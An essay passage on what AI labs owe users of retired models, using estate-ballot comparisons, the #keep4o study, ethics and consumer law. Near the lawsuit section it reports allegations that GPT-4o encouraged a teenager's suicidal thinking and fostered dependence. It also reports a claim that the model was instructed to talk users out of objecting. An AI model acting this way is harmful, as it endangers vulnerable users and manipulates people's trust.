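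The original rules, which the GLA (2018) published in its funding guide, give a vote to social tenants aged 16 or over. Owners can vote if they have lived in their home for at least a year, and so can anyone who has spent a year on the council's housing register. They can all vote even if the landlord doesn't plan to demolish their homes. The landlord writes the offer, which must cover the design, the number and type of homes, and tenants' right to return. An independent body runs the ballot, which should last at least 21 days. Residents vote yes or no, and the offer passes with a simple majority of the votes cast, whatever the turnout.

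Landlords in London nearly always win resident ballots on estate regeneration. They won all of the first 13, with an average turnout of 81%, according to Inside Housing's *All London regeneration ballots passed since introduction*. Siân Berry, then a Green member of the London Assembly, reviewed 21 ballots in *Estate resident ballots, are they working well?* (2022) and found that landlords had lost one. Turnout averaged 72%, and the winning side averaged 80% of the vote. The GLA's *Estate regeneration projects where residents voted in favour of regeneration* (2026) lists 38 ballots that landlords won up to the end of 2025. Landlords have to report only the votes they win, so we can't calculate a success rate from the list.

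The defeat Berry found was at Gilbeys Yard and Juniper Crescent in Camden, where residents rejected demolition by 91 votes to 61, according to Camden New Journal's *Estate regeneration ballot* (2020). The rules let a landlord revise its offer and hold another ballot, and residents of Juniper Crescent voted yes in December 2022. At Bellevue Garden Mansions in Stockwell, 76.3% voted no in autumn 2025 on a turnout of 92.2%, according to *Resident ballot returns majority ‘no’ to proposed demolition plans*. Some months later, residents had still heard nothing about what would happen instead.

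*Left to rot* (Garbett, 2026), a report by a Green Assembly member, draws on visits to estates and an event for residents who felt the process had failed them. It complains that ballots on housing estates almost never include refurbishment, so residents must choose between demolition and further decline. Estate Watch's campaign page, *Estate Ballots*, gives examples, including one from the West Kentish Town estate, where Camden council told residents that if they voted no, they would see no major improvements for at least another five to ten years. A lab would give users the same choice if it asked them to pick between a new model and an unrepaired old one.

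Landlords can also outspend their opponents. Newham council spent more than £350,000 on securing a yes vote at the Carpenters estate, according to the legal charity PILC's *Estate ballots report shows need for residents fund*, which cites the charity's own information request. Berry found no spending limits, no requirement for neutral information and no complaints process.

One-sided offers and campaigns probably increased the yes vote, but they are unlikely to explain an average of 80% on their own. Many residents wanted to leave homes in bad condition. Landlords may also improve an offer until they expect to win, in which case the ballot affects the offer before anyone votes. An Ealing councillor defends ballots for this reason in London Society's *How Do We Get Estate Regeneration Right*, calling them "the mechanism that forces us to have to compromise".

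His example was the High Lane estate, whose residents voted for demolition in 2018 after the council promised new homes by 2026. Garbett reports that by early 2026 the council had moved everyone out but had not replaced its private partner, which had withdrawn three years earlier. The vote gave the council permission to demolish the estate but gave residents no way to make it keep its promise.

### Whether a fair process makes people feel better

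Displaced residents in Lansing who felt that officials had treated them well also felt better about the move, but Hawkins couldn't show that the treatment was the cause. Experiments can test causes more directly. In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley told 179 students that they would have to meet a target in a scheduling task. Some students could give their views before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change the target thought it fairer than students who had no say did.

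People evidently value being heard for its own sake. The result also suggests that a lab could make retiring a model more acceptable by consulting users, even if it never intended to act on what they said. This might work only once, because users who remember a broken promise may react differently from the students, who had little at stake and no such promise to remember.

There is less evidence that a fair process improves well-being. Jerald Greenberg's 2006 study followed 467 nurses at four hospitals, two of which had cut nurses' pay by changing their pay rules. Nurses whose pay fell slept worse, but less so if their supervisors had been trained to treat staff with respect and explain decisions properly. The difference was still there six months later. None of these nurses got a vote on their pay, so the benefit came from how their supervisors treated them.

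A 1976 experiment suggests that knowing what will happen may help as much as controlling it. Richard Schulz studied 40 residents of a retirement home, letting some choose when students would visit them and telling others the times in advance. Both groups did better than residents who had unannounced visits or none, and Schulz found no added benefit from choosing. When he and Barbara Hanusa followed up after the visits ended, the two groups that had benefited had declined. These findings are tentative, since each group had only about ten people, but they give a lab reason to be careful about involving users in one decision and then excluding them from the next.

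On this evidence, a fair process makes people more willing to accept a decision, and respectful treatment and predictability may also make them feel better. A vote might too, but these experiments didn't test one, and none involved people losing something they loved.

### Lost choice in the #keep4o posts

Huiqian Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* examined whether users who complained about losing their choice of model also protested differently. The study covers 1,482 English #keep4o posts from 381 accounts, dated 6 to 14 August 2025. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

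Lai used word lists to find posts that mentioned lost choice, posts that made demands about rights, and posts that expressed grief or attachment. The table shows how often these categories overlapped. The 83 posts that mentioned lost choice include the 41 explicit and 31 coercive ones.

| Wording about lost choice | Posts | Demands about rights | Grief or attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,399 | 14.9% | 13.4% |
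| Any | 83 | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| Explicit, such as "no option" | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that mentioned lost choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to contain demands about rights. The difference comes entirely from the coercive group, where 16 of 31 posts contained such demands. Some of those 16 may have been counted because Lai's lists overlap. The phrase "removed without consent" marked a post as coercive, and the word "consent" marked it as a demand about rights, so a single phrase could put a post in both categories.

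The lists also missed most of the posts they were meant to find. Two people read every post and, judging by the study's accuracy figures, agreed that about 665 described some loss of choice. The word list caught only about 70 of these. Nearly 600 posts about lost choice were therefore counted in the "none" row, so the table mainly compares blunt complaints with everything else.

The results for grief are inconclusive. Grief was somewhat more common in the 31 posts that mentioned lost choice than in the other posts, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from slightly lower to more than double. The ten most active accounts also wrote 28.1% of all the posts, so these 31 may come from only a few people.

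Lai describes the coercive removal of choice as a key catalyst of the protest, but these figures don't establish that. People who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to call a change "forced". The study makes it plausible that offering a choice would answer some of the complaints about rights, but it gives no reason to expect that users would grieve less.

### What OpenAI did after the protests

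Users can have considerable influence without any formal role, as they did when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025. After users objected, the company promised within days to restore the model and to show users which model was answering them. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Sam Altman admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for work "was a mistake". The column recommended giving users at least several months to change models, except where there was a risk of catastrophic harm.

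Altman also said that OpenAI would watch how much people used GPT-4o when deciding how long to keep older models. This made usage rather like a vote, and the result was the 0.1% figure that OpenAI gave in January 2026. That figure left out free users and undercounted occasional ones. The vote was also seriously flawed because many subscribers probably didn't know that their choice of model counted, and because OpenAI, which wanted to retire the model, did the counting.

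The campaign to save the model accuses OpenAI of deliberately deceiving users to keep them subscribed over the holidays. In a press release, #keep4o (2026) says that Altman promised "plenty of advance notice" in August 2025 and said on a livestream on 29 October that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o". It adds that in late November a spokesperson said there was no schedule for removing the model from ChatGPT. Users then got 15 days' notice in January.

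If these quotations are accurate, users had good reason to expect more warning. The quotations don't show that OpenAI was lying in October, because it may have decided to retire the model during the next three months. Its promise of plenty of notice is harder to excuse, although the promise was so vague that OpenAI could argue 15 days was enough.

The campaign also alleges that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to "frame the transition to a newer model as positive, safe, and beneficial". If that is true, the instruction would belong on the bottom rung of Arnstein's ladder, because OpenAI would have been using people's trust in the model to talk them out of objecting.

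The press release is unreliable on research. It says Lai proved the protest was "mathematically predictable" and that users who lost their choice were twice as likely to join it. Every post in Lai's sample came from someone already using the campaign's hashtag, so the study can't compare users who joined with users who didn't.

The campaign's survey of 604 users is more useful, though it probably reached mostly supporters. Some respondents used GPT-4o to cope with a disability, and 79% of this group said OpenAI's automatic switching between models had made it harder or impossible to use. A lab can't identify such people from usage counts, but it could find them by asking users.

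In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and changed parts of its Model Spec in response. Neither exercise was about when to withdraw a model. Anthropic does conduct interviews about retirement before it withdraws a model, but it interviews the model rather than users.

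### Who should have a say

A vote of all users would probably ignore the people most affected. Suppose an app has 100 million users and 100,000 of them, or 0.1%, still use the old model. All 100,000 vote to keep it. Only 1% of the other users vote, and 60% of those want the chips for something else:

For retirement: 999,000 × 0.6 = 599,400

Against: 999,000 × 0.4 + 100,000 = 499,600

If people who don't use the old model can vote on retiring it, it can lose even when all its users vote to keep it and most of its opponents have little at stake. But if only a model's own users could vote, they would have no reason to consider what else the lab could do with the chips that run it, and the lab might have to keep every model indefinitely.

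Votes on London housing estates have the same difficulty. Putney News' *Alton Estate residents vote yes to £100m redevelopment* reported that 3,395 people could vote in October 2025 on a plan to demolish and rebuild parts of the Alton estate. The plan affects all of them, but not equally. Higher turnout among the most affected residents sometimes corrects for this a little. At the Tustin estate in 2021, turnout was 73% in the low-rise homes due for demolition and 53% in the towers that were staying, according to Southwark Council's *Tustin Estate*.

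A lab could deal with this by asking the two groups different questions. It could ask all users how they would balance old models against faster or cheaper new ones, and give the old model's users the main say over how that model is retired. It should publish the two sets of answers separately so that the larger group's answers don't obscure the smaller group's.

The second group should also include people who have already lost access. London's rules require landlords to hold the ballot before they relocate anyone. Where relocation began before the rules existed, former residents with a right to return could also vote. For GPT-4o, this would have meant including the free users who lost it in August 2025.

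### Reaching people who don't post or vote

At Alton, the yes side won 82.4% of the vote, but only 41.5% of eligible residents took part, so about 34% of eligible residents voted yes. Putney News asked residents why they hadn't voted (*They're going to do what they want anyway*, 2025). Some said they never received a ballot paper. Two Polish women had received something but couldn't read English well enough to understand it, and they liked the plan when they heard what it was. Others thought voting would make no difference.

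More publicity would solve only some of these problems. A lab can show a short question inside the app, in the user's own language, and repeat it for people who were away. People who expect the lab to ignore them will need evidence that an earlier consultation changed something.

A random sample measures users' opinions better than an open poll. If a lab drew 1,000 names from everyone who had used the model in the past six months and all of them answered, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Many wouldn't answer, though, so the lab would have to follow up with some of them to find out whether their views differed. An open poll could attract 50,000 answers, but the result might still mainly reflect how well campaigners had organised people to respond.

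Users in the sample could answer the adapted questions on dependence and identity that distinguished Dana from Owen. The lab would then not have to read users' conversations to work out who was attached.

### What to leave open

Sometimes a lab can't let users decide whether to keep a model. Similarly, London landlords who need to demolish homes to protect residents' safety can ask the Greater London Authority (GLA) to exempt them from balloting residents, and the GLA decides whether to agree (*Estate regeneration projects with an exemption to the Resident Ballot Requirement*, 2026). A lab that cites safety or cost makes this decision itself, so its claim would be more credible if an outside reviewer could check the evidence in confidence.

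Even when the retirement is certain, the lab can leave the date, the replacement and the terms of access open. It could offer a choice of dates within a range it can support, and Dana might ask for an extra month to finish a manual. She could also test two possible replacements on her own chapters and report which one followed her instructions better. The lab would learn more from that than from asking her whether she approved of the change.

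Owen would care more about the terms of access. If keeping the model running cost $1.75 per person per month, as in the earlier invented example, the lab could ask how many people would pay $5. It could also ask whether they would accept a version closed to new users, or one that passed conversations about self-harm to a safer model. If a dangerous fault ruled out further access, he could still say what he wanted to keep, such as a voice or a readable copy of his conversations.

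Before the lab asks users, it should say what it will do with each possible answer. For example, it might promise to keep the model for another year if 20,000 people agreed to pay. Users could then check whether it had kept the promise. London's rules require annual progress reports after a successful ballot, but High Lane's residents also needed a remedy, such as automatic refunds or an extension if the promised replacement was late.

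Consultation can also prolong people's anxiety. The chair of the residents' association at Bellevue Garden Mansions called the two years before the vote "overwhelmingly stressful", even though his side won. If a lab has already decided to retire a model, it can avoid some of this anxiety by saying so on the first day and asking only about what users can still change.

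## What a lab owes the users of a model it retires

Advance notice, continued access and consultation would each help some users, but that alone doesn't give a lab a duty to provide them. It has a duty only if something it has done, or something about its users' situation, entitles them to more than goodwill. If a lab owes users only what it promised, it can retire a model immediately as long as it promised nothing. But if encouraging users to rely on the model also creates a duty, the lab can owe them something even without a promise.

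### Promises

After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI promised more warning but didn't say how many days. The wording was either "plenty of advance notice" or, according to tianpan.co's *Why Deprecating an AI Feature Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), "substantial notice". In January 2026 OpenAI made a narrower promise, to "always be clear about what's changing and when". That covers silent updates as well as retirements, but a lab could keep it by announcing a change on the day it happens.

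Anthropic's promises to notify developers and store model weights are easier to check, but it could keep its promise about weights without ever running a retired model again.

A lab's duties to the users of a model it retires can't come only from its promises, because a lab could then avoid every duty by promising nothing. Only labs that made public commitments could be accused of breaking their word.

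### Reliance that the lab encouraged

People can acquire duties without promising anything. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) starts from T. M. Scanlon's principle that someone who deliberately leads another person to form expectations, knowing that person will rely on those expectations, takes on obligations about them. In Lange's example, a financial adviser spends months winning a client's trust. She talks to him about her fears and her family and comes to depend on his support. He can't then escape his obligations by saying he never formally promised anything. If he was following a script that his firm had designed to build trust, the firm has obligations too.

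Lange thinks the makers of companion apps are like the firm because they give a chatbot a name, a warm manner and a memory of what the user has confided, know that people will come to rely on it, and profit when they do. Terms of service that let the company change anything at any time don't cancel the obligation, because they are written for a customer, while the chatbot behaves like the user's friend.

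Lange says a company need not keep a relationship going forever, but it must not encourage reliance while withholding the protections that reliance calls for. A company that can't guarantee continuity should either stop implying it or offer users portable records, help with moving, and advance notice of personality changes, with a period in which they can opt out.

Lange is much less generous to people who depend on tools. When an office suite fails its users, he writes, they are "disappointed but not wronged". On this view Dana, the invented editor of technical manuals, would have no complaint. That conclusion seems hasty, because Scanlon's principle isn't restricted to personal relationships. Suppose the lab advertises that detailed custom instructions will make the model work her way, and she spends months writing them. The lab has then deliberately led her to rely on the model. According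 to tianpan.co, long-term users also learn where a model tends to go wrong and adjust how far they trust it, and a replacement makes that knowledge useless. Dana's loss is easier to make good than Owen's, but that affects the size of her claim more than whether she has one.

Most ChatGPT users fall between these cases, since OpenAI didn't build the product for companionship. Lange argues that a lab which foresees people using its model as a companion, and allows it, has weaker obligations of the same kind. It must either design the model to step back when a conversation becomes companion-like or accept responsibility for what it permits. Labs have reason to expect such use. In a British survey of 750 people, reported in the Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025), nearly one in 20 said they relied on AI for emotional support.

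### Vulnerability and who controls it

Lange's main argument is that the company holds the power in a user's relationship with a chatbot. The user confides in the chatbot, but the company decides how it responds and can change those responses for everyone at once. He compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides beneath a balcony and gives Christian the words to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane knew, she couldn't hold Christian accountable for words that weren't his, and she couldn't reach Cyrano by speaking to Christian. Similarly, a user who asks a changed companion why it has turned cold is talking to something that didn't make the decision. If the company restores the old version, that is another product decision, and the user still gets no apology from anyone inside the relationship.

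Lange thinks the makers of companion apps should have duties at least as strict as those of doctors and lawyers. All of them have power over vulnerable people, but patients and clients usually arrive already ill or facing a lawsuit, whereas a companion app's design helps make its users vulnerable. He suggests independent review of updates that affect established relationships and restrictions on making money from intimate disclosures.

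It is hard to establish how much of its users' vulnerability a company creates. Many of Soulmate's users had taken up the app after a bereavement or because they were isolated, so their loneliness came before the attachment the company created. The company's duties don't seem to depend on how much of the vulnerability it caused, since an adviser who deliberately wins the trust of an already frail client has more reason to be careful.

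Family law offers a template for such duties. The legal scholar Clare Huntington proposes adapting its principles of vulnerability, duty and care to AI companions, according to Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*. Divorce law lets couples end a marriage but regulates how they do it, and often requires one partner to support the other for a time. A lab could have comparable duties to users when it retires a model, without having to keep the model available.

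Lange thinks the wrong lies in designing a product to encourage expectations that the company won't guarantee, so a company can commit this wrong without ever changing or retiring a model. On this view, the remedy is to design future models to encourage fewer such expectations. Campaigners for old models may not like this remedy. It comes too late for people who are already attached, and making their model more distant would itself be the kind of change they fear.

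### Plans that depend on a place

In the interview *Anna Stilz on Occupancy Rights* (Public Ethics Radio, 2013), the political philosopher argues that expelling people from where they live is wrong because they have "located life plans". These are projects, relationships and commitments that are fundamental to their lives and depend on being in a certain area. People may rely on the local economy for work, a church for worship, or friends who live close by. When the United States removed the Cherokee, it destroyed the lives they had built. Stilz concludes that people have a right to go on living in such an area and using it. This occupancy right doesn't depend on owning property, so homeless people and children have it too.

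So the comparison doesn't fail just because users only rent a model. Clare Heyward (2020), in *Territory, self-determination, and climate change*, a commentary on a later book by Stilz, explains that economic practices need a certain type of place, whereas personal relationships and attachment to a locality need one particular place. A dairy farmer who has to move can start again on other good pasture. The distinction fits models well. Dana needs a certain type of model, while Owen, who confides in his model most nights, needs that particular model.

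Heyward also argues that people can lose a place without leaving it. Nobody has moved the Inuit hunters, but they can't carry on their way of life because the ice is thinning and the animals have changed their routes. She proposes a right against this kind of loss, alongside Stilz's right not to be removed. A lab that rewrites a model's personality does something similar to users who keep using the app.

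The argument is weaker for software than for land, for two reasons unrelated to ownership. Expulsion from land can take away someone's work, friends and place of worship at once, while a model's retirement usually takes away one part of a user's life. People also have good reason to expect a valley to outlast them, whereas Anthropic tells users to expect a model to be retired after about a year. That warning weakens the claims of people who build plans around the model, though a company can't use this defence if its companion app tells users it will always be there.

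The most serious difficulty in extending an occupancy right to a model is that the right mainly requires other people to leave residents alone. Land stays there without any effort from whoever wants to expel them, but a model is available only while the lab supplies chips and staff. A user who claims a right to the model is therefore asking the lab to keep working. People can have a right to someone else's work, but they need a further reason why this particular company must do it. That reason could be that the lab encouraged users to rely on the model. Stilz's argument therefore explains what Owen loses better than it explains why the lab must prevent the loss.

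In the interview, Stilz says that when two groups need the same territory for incompatible uses, both must make concessions so that each can keep the core of its way of life. An old model's users share chips with everyone else, so they couldn't insist on unlimited, instant replies, nor could other users insist on having every chip. A slower version of the old model with a daily limit might preserve most of what Owen values. Stilz also thinks that claims to return can lapse after a generation or more, once the descendants of expelled people flourish elsewhere, although claims to compensation may remain. Likewise, a user who has settled happily with a new model might have no claim to the old one but still deserve some compensation for a badly handled change.

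### Property and the self

In *Property and Personhood*, Margaret Radin (1982) argues that people become who they are partly through some of their possessions. For example, insurance money fully compensates a jeweller for a stolen wedding ring, but neither money nor a replacement can compensate a loving wearer. Radin calls the jeweller's ring fungible property and the wearer's ring personal property, and she thinks personal property has a stronger claim to protection. It matters that people can expect to keep an object because their plans, as well as their memories, can be tied to it.

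By this test, Owen's model is personal, while Dana's is fungible because her loss ends when a replacement follows her instructions. But Radin doesn't think strong feelings are enough, since people can also be attached to things in ways that harm them. She would deny special protection where there is a moral consensus that being bound up with that kind of thing is inconsistent with a healthy self. There is no such consensus about chatbots, because many people disapprove of confiding in them but others think it is harmless or helpful. Disapproval alone therefore wouldn't disqualify Owen. Even if it did, his model would count as fungible property, and he could still expect a refund.

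Users rely on a model they don't own, much as tenants rely on their flats. According to the law review note *Security of Tenure for the Residential Tenant*, landlord and tenant law has to choose between the landlord's freedom to do as she likes with her property and the security of a tenant who has relied on it. A flat can be fungible to the landlord and personal to the tenant. Similarly, the lab regards the retired model as an old product, while Owen regards it as a confidant. However, a tenant has possession of a particular flat, while Owen shares his model with perhaps a million others and has no right to exclude any of them.

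An economic argument avoids these questions about the self. In an article on rent control in Ontario, Iacobucci compares Radin's view with a libertarian and an economic one, and treats rent control as a substitute for long-term contracts. Moving is costly once tenants have settled in, so the landlord can take advantage of them unless they have the kind of protection they could have negotiated at the start. Users who build their work around a model are in a similar position. A lab could sell them a fixed term, such as two years' access at a known price. Large customers can sometimes already buy something similar, in the form of dedicated capacity. A fixed term would suit Dana very well without requiring anyone to decide whether her attachment was healthy.

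### Dispossession and eviction

According to Wu's summary, Luo and a co-author argue in *Deprecation as Dispossession* (2026) that withdrawing a model can dispossess users by disrupting their established relationships and patterns of use, and that existing law and ethics don't adequately address these losses. The subtitle refers to an "emerging civil rights gap".

"Dispossession" fits some of what users lose. They wrote the instructions and half of every conversation, and they designed the characters, so a company that deletes these takes away something they made. The word fits the model less well, because users never possessed it. The lab also took the model from everyone equally, whereas civil rights law usually deals with people who are treated worse than others. The best case for applying that law here concerns disabled users, such as those in the #keep4o survey. A lab might owe them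 an alternative they can use equally well, as an employer may have to adjust a workplace for a disabled employee, without owing everyone GPT-4o.

L. Y. Zhang makes a related argument from property law in Ostensible Paradox's *The Deployment Problem*. Zhang thinks contract law fails users because they agreed to terms that allow changes at any time. Ostensible Paradox's *Why Property Not Contract or Tort* adds that no court has recognised a duty of care to preserve an AI's personality, and that consumer law protects people against broken promises, whereas these attachments grew out of use. Zhang proposes treating what a user has invested in a companion as a legal interest, and destroying it without notice as constructive eviction, which normally means that a landlord has forced a tenant to leave by making the home unlivable.

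No court has to accept this theory, and it would protect users less than the word "eviction" suggests. In much of the United States, a landlord can end a month-to-month tenancy without giving a reason if the tenant gets notice, often 30 days. If courts treated Owen like such a tenant, he would still lose the model, but with about twice the notice that GPT-4o's users had.

### The case against a duty to keep old models

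Companies discontinue products constantly, and customers rarely feel wronged. A bakery can stop making someone's favourite bread, and a publisher can end a magazine that a reader has taken for thirty years. Monthly subscribers have received what they paid for when the month ends. A duty to keep a model available would also last indefinitely, because somebody will nearly always prefer the old one.

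Keeping an old model running for the users who prefer it takes chips that could shorten waiting times, serve free users or run a model that is better at noticing a medical emergency. In a 2026 blog post, *Model Deprecation Runs on the Provider's Calendar*, the software company Kovrr complains that labs set notice periods by their need to free computing capacity rather than by how much time customers need. The complaint is reasonable, but so is the labs' need for capacity. Some people lose out however a lab uses the chips, and those who would gain from a new model don't campaign for it because they don't yet know what they are missing.

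A duty to preserve any model that enough people are attached to could also give labs bad incentives. If a lab could charge those users for access, it would profit from making its models harder to leave. If it had to bear the cost itself, it would have a reason to discourage attachment and might make every model colder than people want. A duty to give notice avoids most of this problem, because the lab must run the model for the same number of weeks however many people are attached to it.

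Finally, some attachments are bad for the people who have them, and a duty based on attachment would protect those attachments most strongly. The Bennett School article cites research by MIT and OpenAI in which people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. This suggests that heavy use is poor evidence of benefit, though it doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them, because lonely people may use it more.

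These are strong objections to keeping every model running forever, but they are much weaker against duties about how a lab retires one. The bakery can close without owing anyone bread, but if it had spent a year persuading a café to build its menu around one loaf, the café could reasonably expect some warning.

Some critics reject even a well-managed retirement. *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025) argues that deprecations are wrong because they are wholly or partly irreversible and close off options too early. Irreversibility is a good reason to keep a model's weights, but a much weaker reason to run the model continuously once the lab has kept them.

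### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Some families think OpenAI should never have released GPT-4o in the form it did. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at age 16. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged his suicidal thinking and helped him plan his death, that OpenAI designed the model to foster psychological dependence, and that the company cut short its safety testing. OpenAI denies causing his death. In a court filing that November, it said that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

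Seven more suits followed in California on 6 November 2025. Four concerned suicides, and three came from people who alleged that ChatGPT had given them delusions or caused other psychological harm. In October 2026 OpenAI still faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, according to Tech Policy Press. Florida sued in June, and the attorneys general of eight other states sued on 14 October. The states' complaints concern ChatGPT in general and allege that OpenAI presented it as safe when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

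The plaintiffs object to some of the same qualities that other users campaigned to keep, including GPT-4o's warmth and its readiness to agree. Both groups may be right about their own experience, since a model that helps one person through a hard time can worsen another person's crisis. A lab has duties to both. Families in these cases may also need the model as evidence, which is another reason for a lab to store the weights after retiring it.

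OpenAI has said it wants people to depend less on its models. Wu notes that in August 2025 the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It said its concern was exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Radin draws a similar distinction between attachments that support a healthy self and ones that undermine it. OpenAI's stated concern does not cover Owen, who meets his deadlines and talks to the model in the evening.

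### Whether a safety reason cancels the other duties

If a model is dangerous, the lab may have a duty to withdraw it that outweighs any duty to keep it. It does not follow that the lab has no duty to warn users, explain the decision and help them. Lange holds that an outweighed duty still exists and still affects how people should act. A doctor who breaks a lunch appointment to treat an emergency does the right thing but should still call to apologise.

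Medicine has a closer parallel. Many American doctors tried to reduce their use of opioid painkillers because the drugs can be addictive and fatal. In April 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that it had received reports of serious harm, including suicide, when physically dependent patients stopped these drugs suddenly or cut the dose too fast. It told doctors to agree a plan with each patient to reduce the dose gradually. Even though the drug's danger was a reason to end the treatment, the patient's dependence was a reason to do so carefully.

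Chatbots don't cause physical withdrawal, so the comparison shows only that a product and its removal can both be dangerous. The forum study by Do and colleagues gives some reason to think this is true of chatbots, since suicidal language rose immediately after changes to AI companions. A lab that retires a model because some users are at risk should expect the same people to be at risk on the day it disappears. It could warn them personally, show them crisis services in their country, and avoid switching the model off late on a Friday.

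A lab still owes users an explanation when an emergency leaves no time for notice. If anything, users need it more when the reason is safety, because some of them may have acted on the model's advice. But a company facing lawsuits has a motive to avoid calling its own product dangerous, so it may tell users only about low usage and better replacements.

### What existing law requires

The European Union's Digital Content Directive, which has applied since January 2022, comes closest to a general rule. It covers consumers who pay for a digital service and many who provide personal data instead. Under Article 19, a company may change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed only if the contract gives a valid reason for the change, users pay nothing extra and the company tells them clearly. The directive's introductory text lists growing user numbers and other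 important operational reasons as valid, so a shortage of chips would probably qualify.

If the change harms a user's access to the service or use of it in more than a minor way, the company must also tell the user reasonably far in advance. The user can then leave free of charge within 30 days and recover money paid for any unused period. The user does not have this right if the company lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost. The directive therefore gives labs a small incentive to offer legacy access, though they can let users leave instead.

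Removing one model from a continuing app and altering a model's personality both look like changes of this kind. It is harder to show that the harm is more than minor. The directive's test is objective, based on the nature and purpose of the service and on what is normal for services of the same type. A lab could argue that a more capable model with a different manner is no worse for a general assistant. That argument would be much weaker for a companion app, where the personality is most of what people pay for. If a court found the harm more than minor, a removal without warning, like that of GPT-4o in August 2025, would be hard to defend. The directive covers much less when a company closes a service altogether, beyond refunds for time already paid for.

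These rights also belong only to consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. Dana uses her model for work, so unless national law extends the protection, she would have to rely on her contract.

The companion chatbot laws in California, New York and Washington State do not regulate how a company retires a chatbot or changes its personality. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI where someone might otherwise be misled, to have a protocol for suicidal users, and to remind minors regularly to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The Bennett School article argues that disclosure will probably achieve little, since people can know they are talking to software and feel just as attached. New York has required similar disclosures and crisis protocols since November 2025. Washington's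 law, passed in 2026, takes effect in January 2027 and also restricts manipulative techniques aimed at minors.

American consumer law's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices could still apply in some cases. In 2016 Nest, a sister company of Google, shut down the service behind the Revolv hub, a $300 device for controlling lights and locks, and the hubs stopped working. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission considered whether this was unfair, because buyers would not have expected a company to disable something they owned. They closed the investigation without action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and was offering refunds. The case suggests that Zhang is too pessimistic in saying consumer law protects only against broken promises. But Revolv's customers had bought a device, and a monthly subscriber to an AI model would find it harder to show that they expected it to keep working.

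| Law | Retirement of a model | Change of personality |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Content Directive | Advance notice and a right to leave, if the harm is more than minor | The same |
| California, New York and Washington chatbot laws | Not covered | Not covered |
| US ban on unfair and deceptive practices | Possible, but untested for models | Possible, but untested for models |
| China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI | Advance warning when a service ends | No duty to tell users |

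These gaps exist partly because lawmakers have mostly thought of chatbots as tools or as a danger to children. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, compared seven frameworks for governing AI and found that all of them treat every conversation with an AI as tool use. They propose that companies assess effects on users' relationships, much as builders assess effects on the environment. Such an assessment would be most useful before a company retires a model, while it can still change its plans.

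### What Dana and Owen are owed

These grounds give a lab different duties to different users. Suppose Dana pays for a model as part of a writing tool, while Owen talks to one every day in an app sold for companionship. Each company is about to retire its model.

| Ground | Dana | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The notice and service her company promised | The same, plus whatever the app promised about lasting |
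| Encouraged reliance | Time to test a replacement, and perhaps a refund (on Lange's view, nothing beyond her contract) | Notice, portable records and help with moving |
| Vulnerability | Very little | A careful ending and limits on the use of what he confided |
| Disrupted plans | Another tool of the same type | That particular model, within a fair share of the chips |
| Property and the self | A refund or an equivalent tool | The strongest claim to continued access, unless the attachment harms him |
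| No duty to continue a product | Service until her paid period ends | Service until his paid period ends |
| EU consumer law | Usually nothing, because she uses it for work | Notice, a right to leave and a refund, if the harm is more than minor |

Dana's case is fairly easy to settle. She is owed time and a working substitute on several grounds, and her company can provide both at modest cost. The law protects her least, although her loss is the easiest to measure and repair.

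The grounds all support a decent ending for Owen if the company retires the model, but they differ on whether it should retire it. Those that favour continued access depend on his attachment being good for him, which the company is badly placed to judge because it profits from that attachment. They also depend on how much his access burdens other people. If the model has no dangerous fault and enough users like Owen will pay the full cost of running it, the argument from scarce chips is much weaker. The company could still refuse to keep the model running, but having a newer one to sell would not be a good enough reason.
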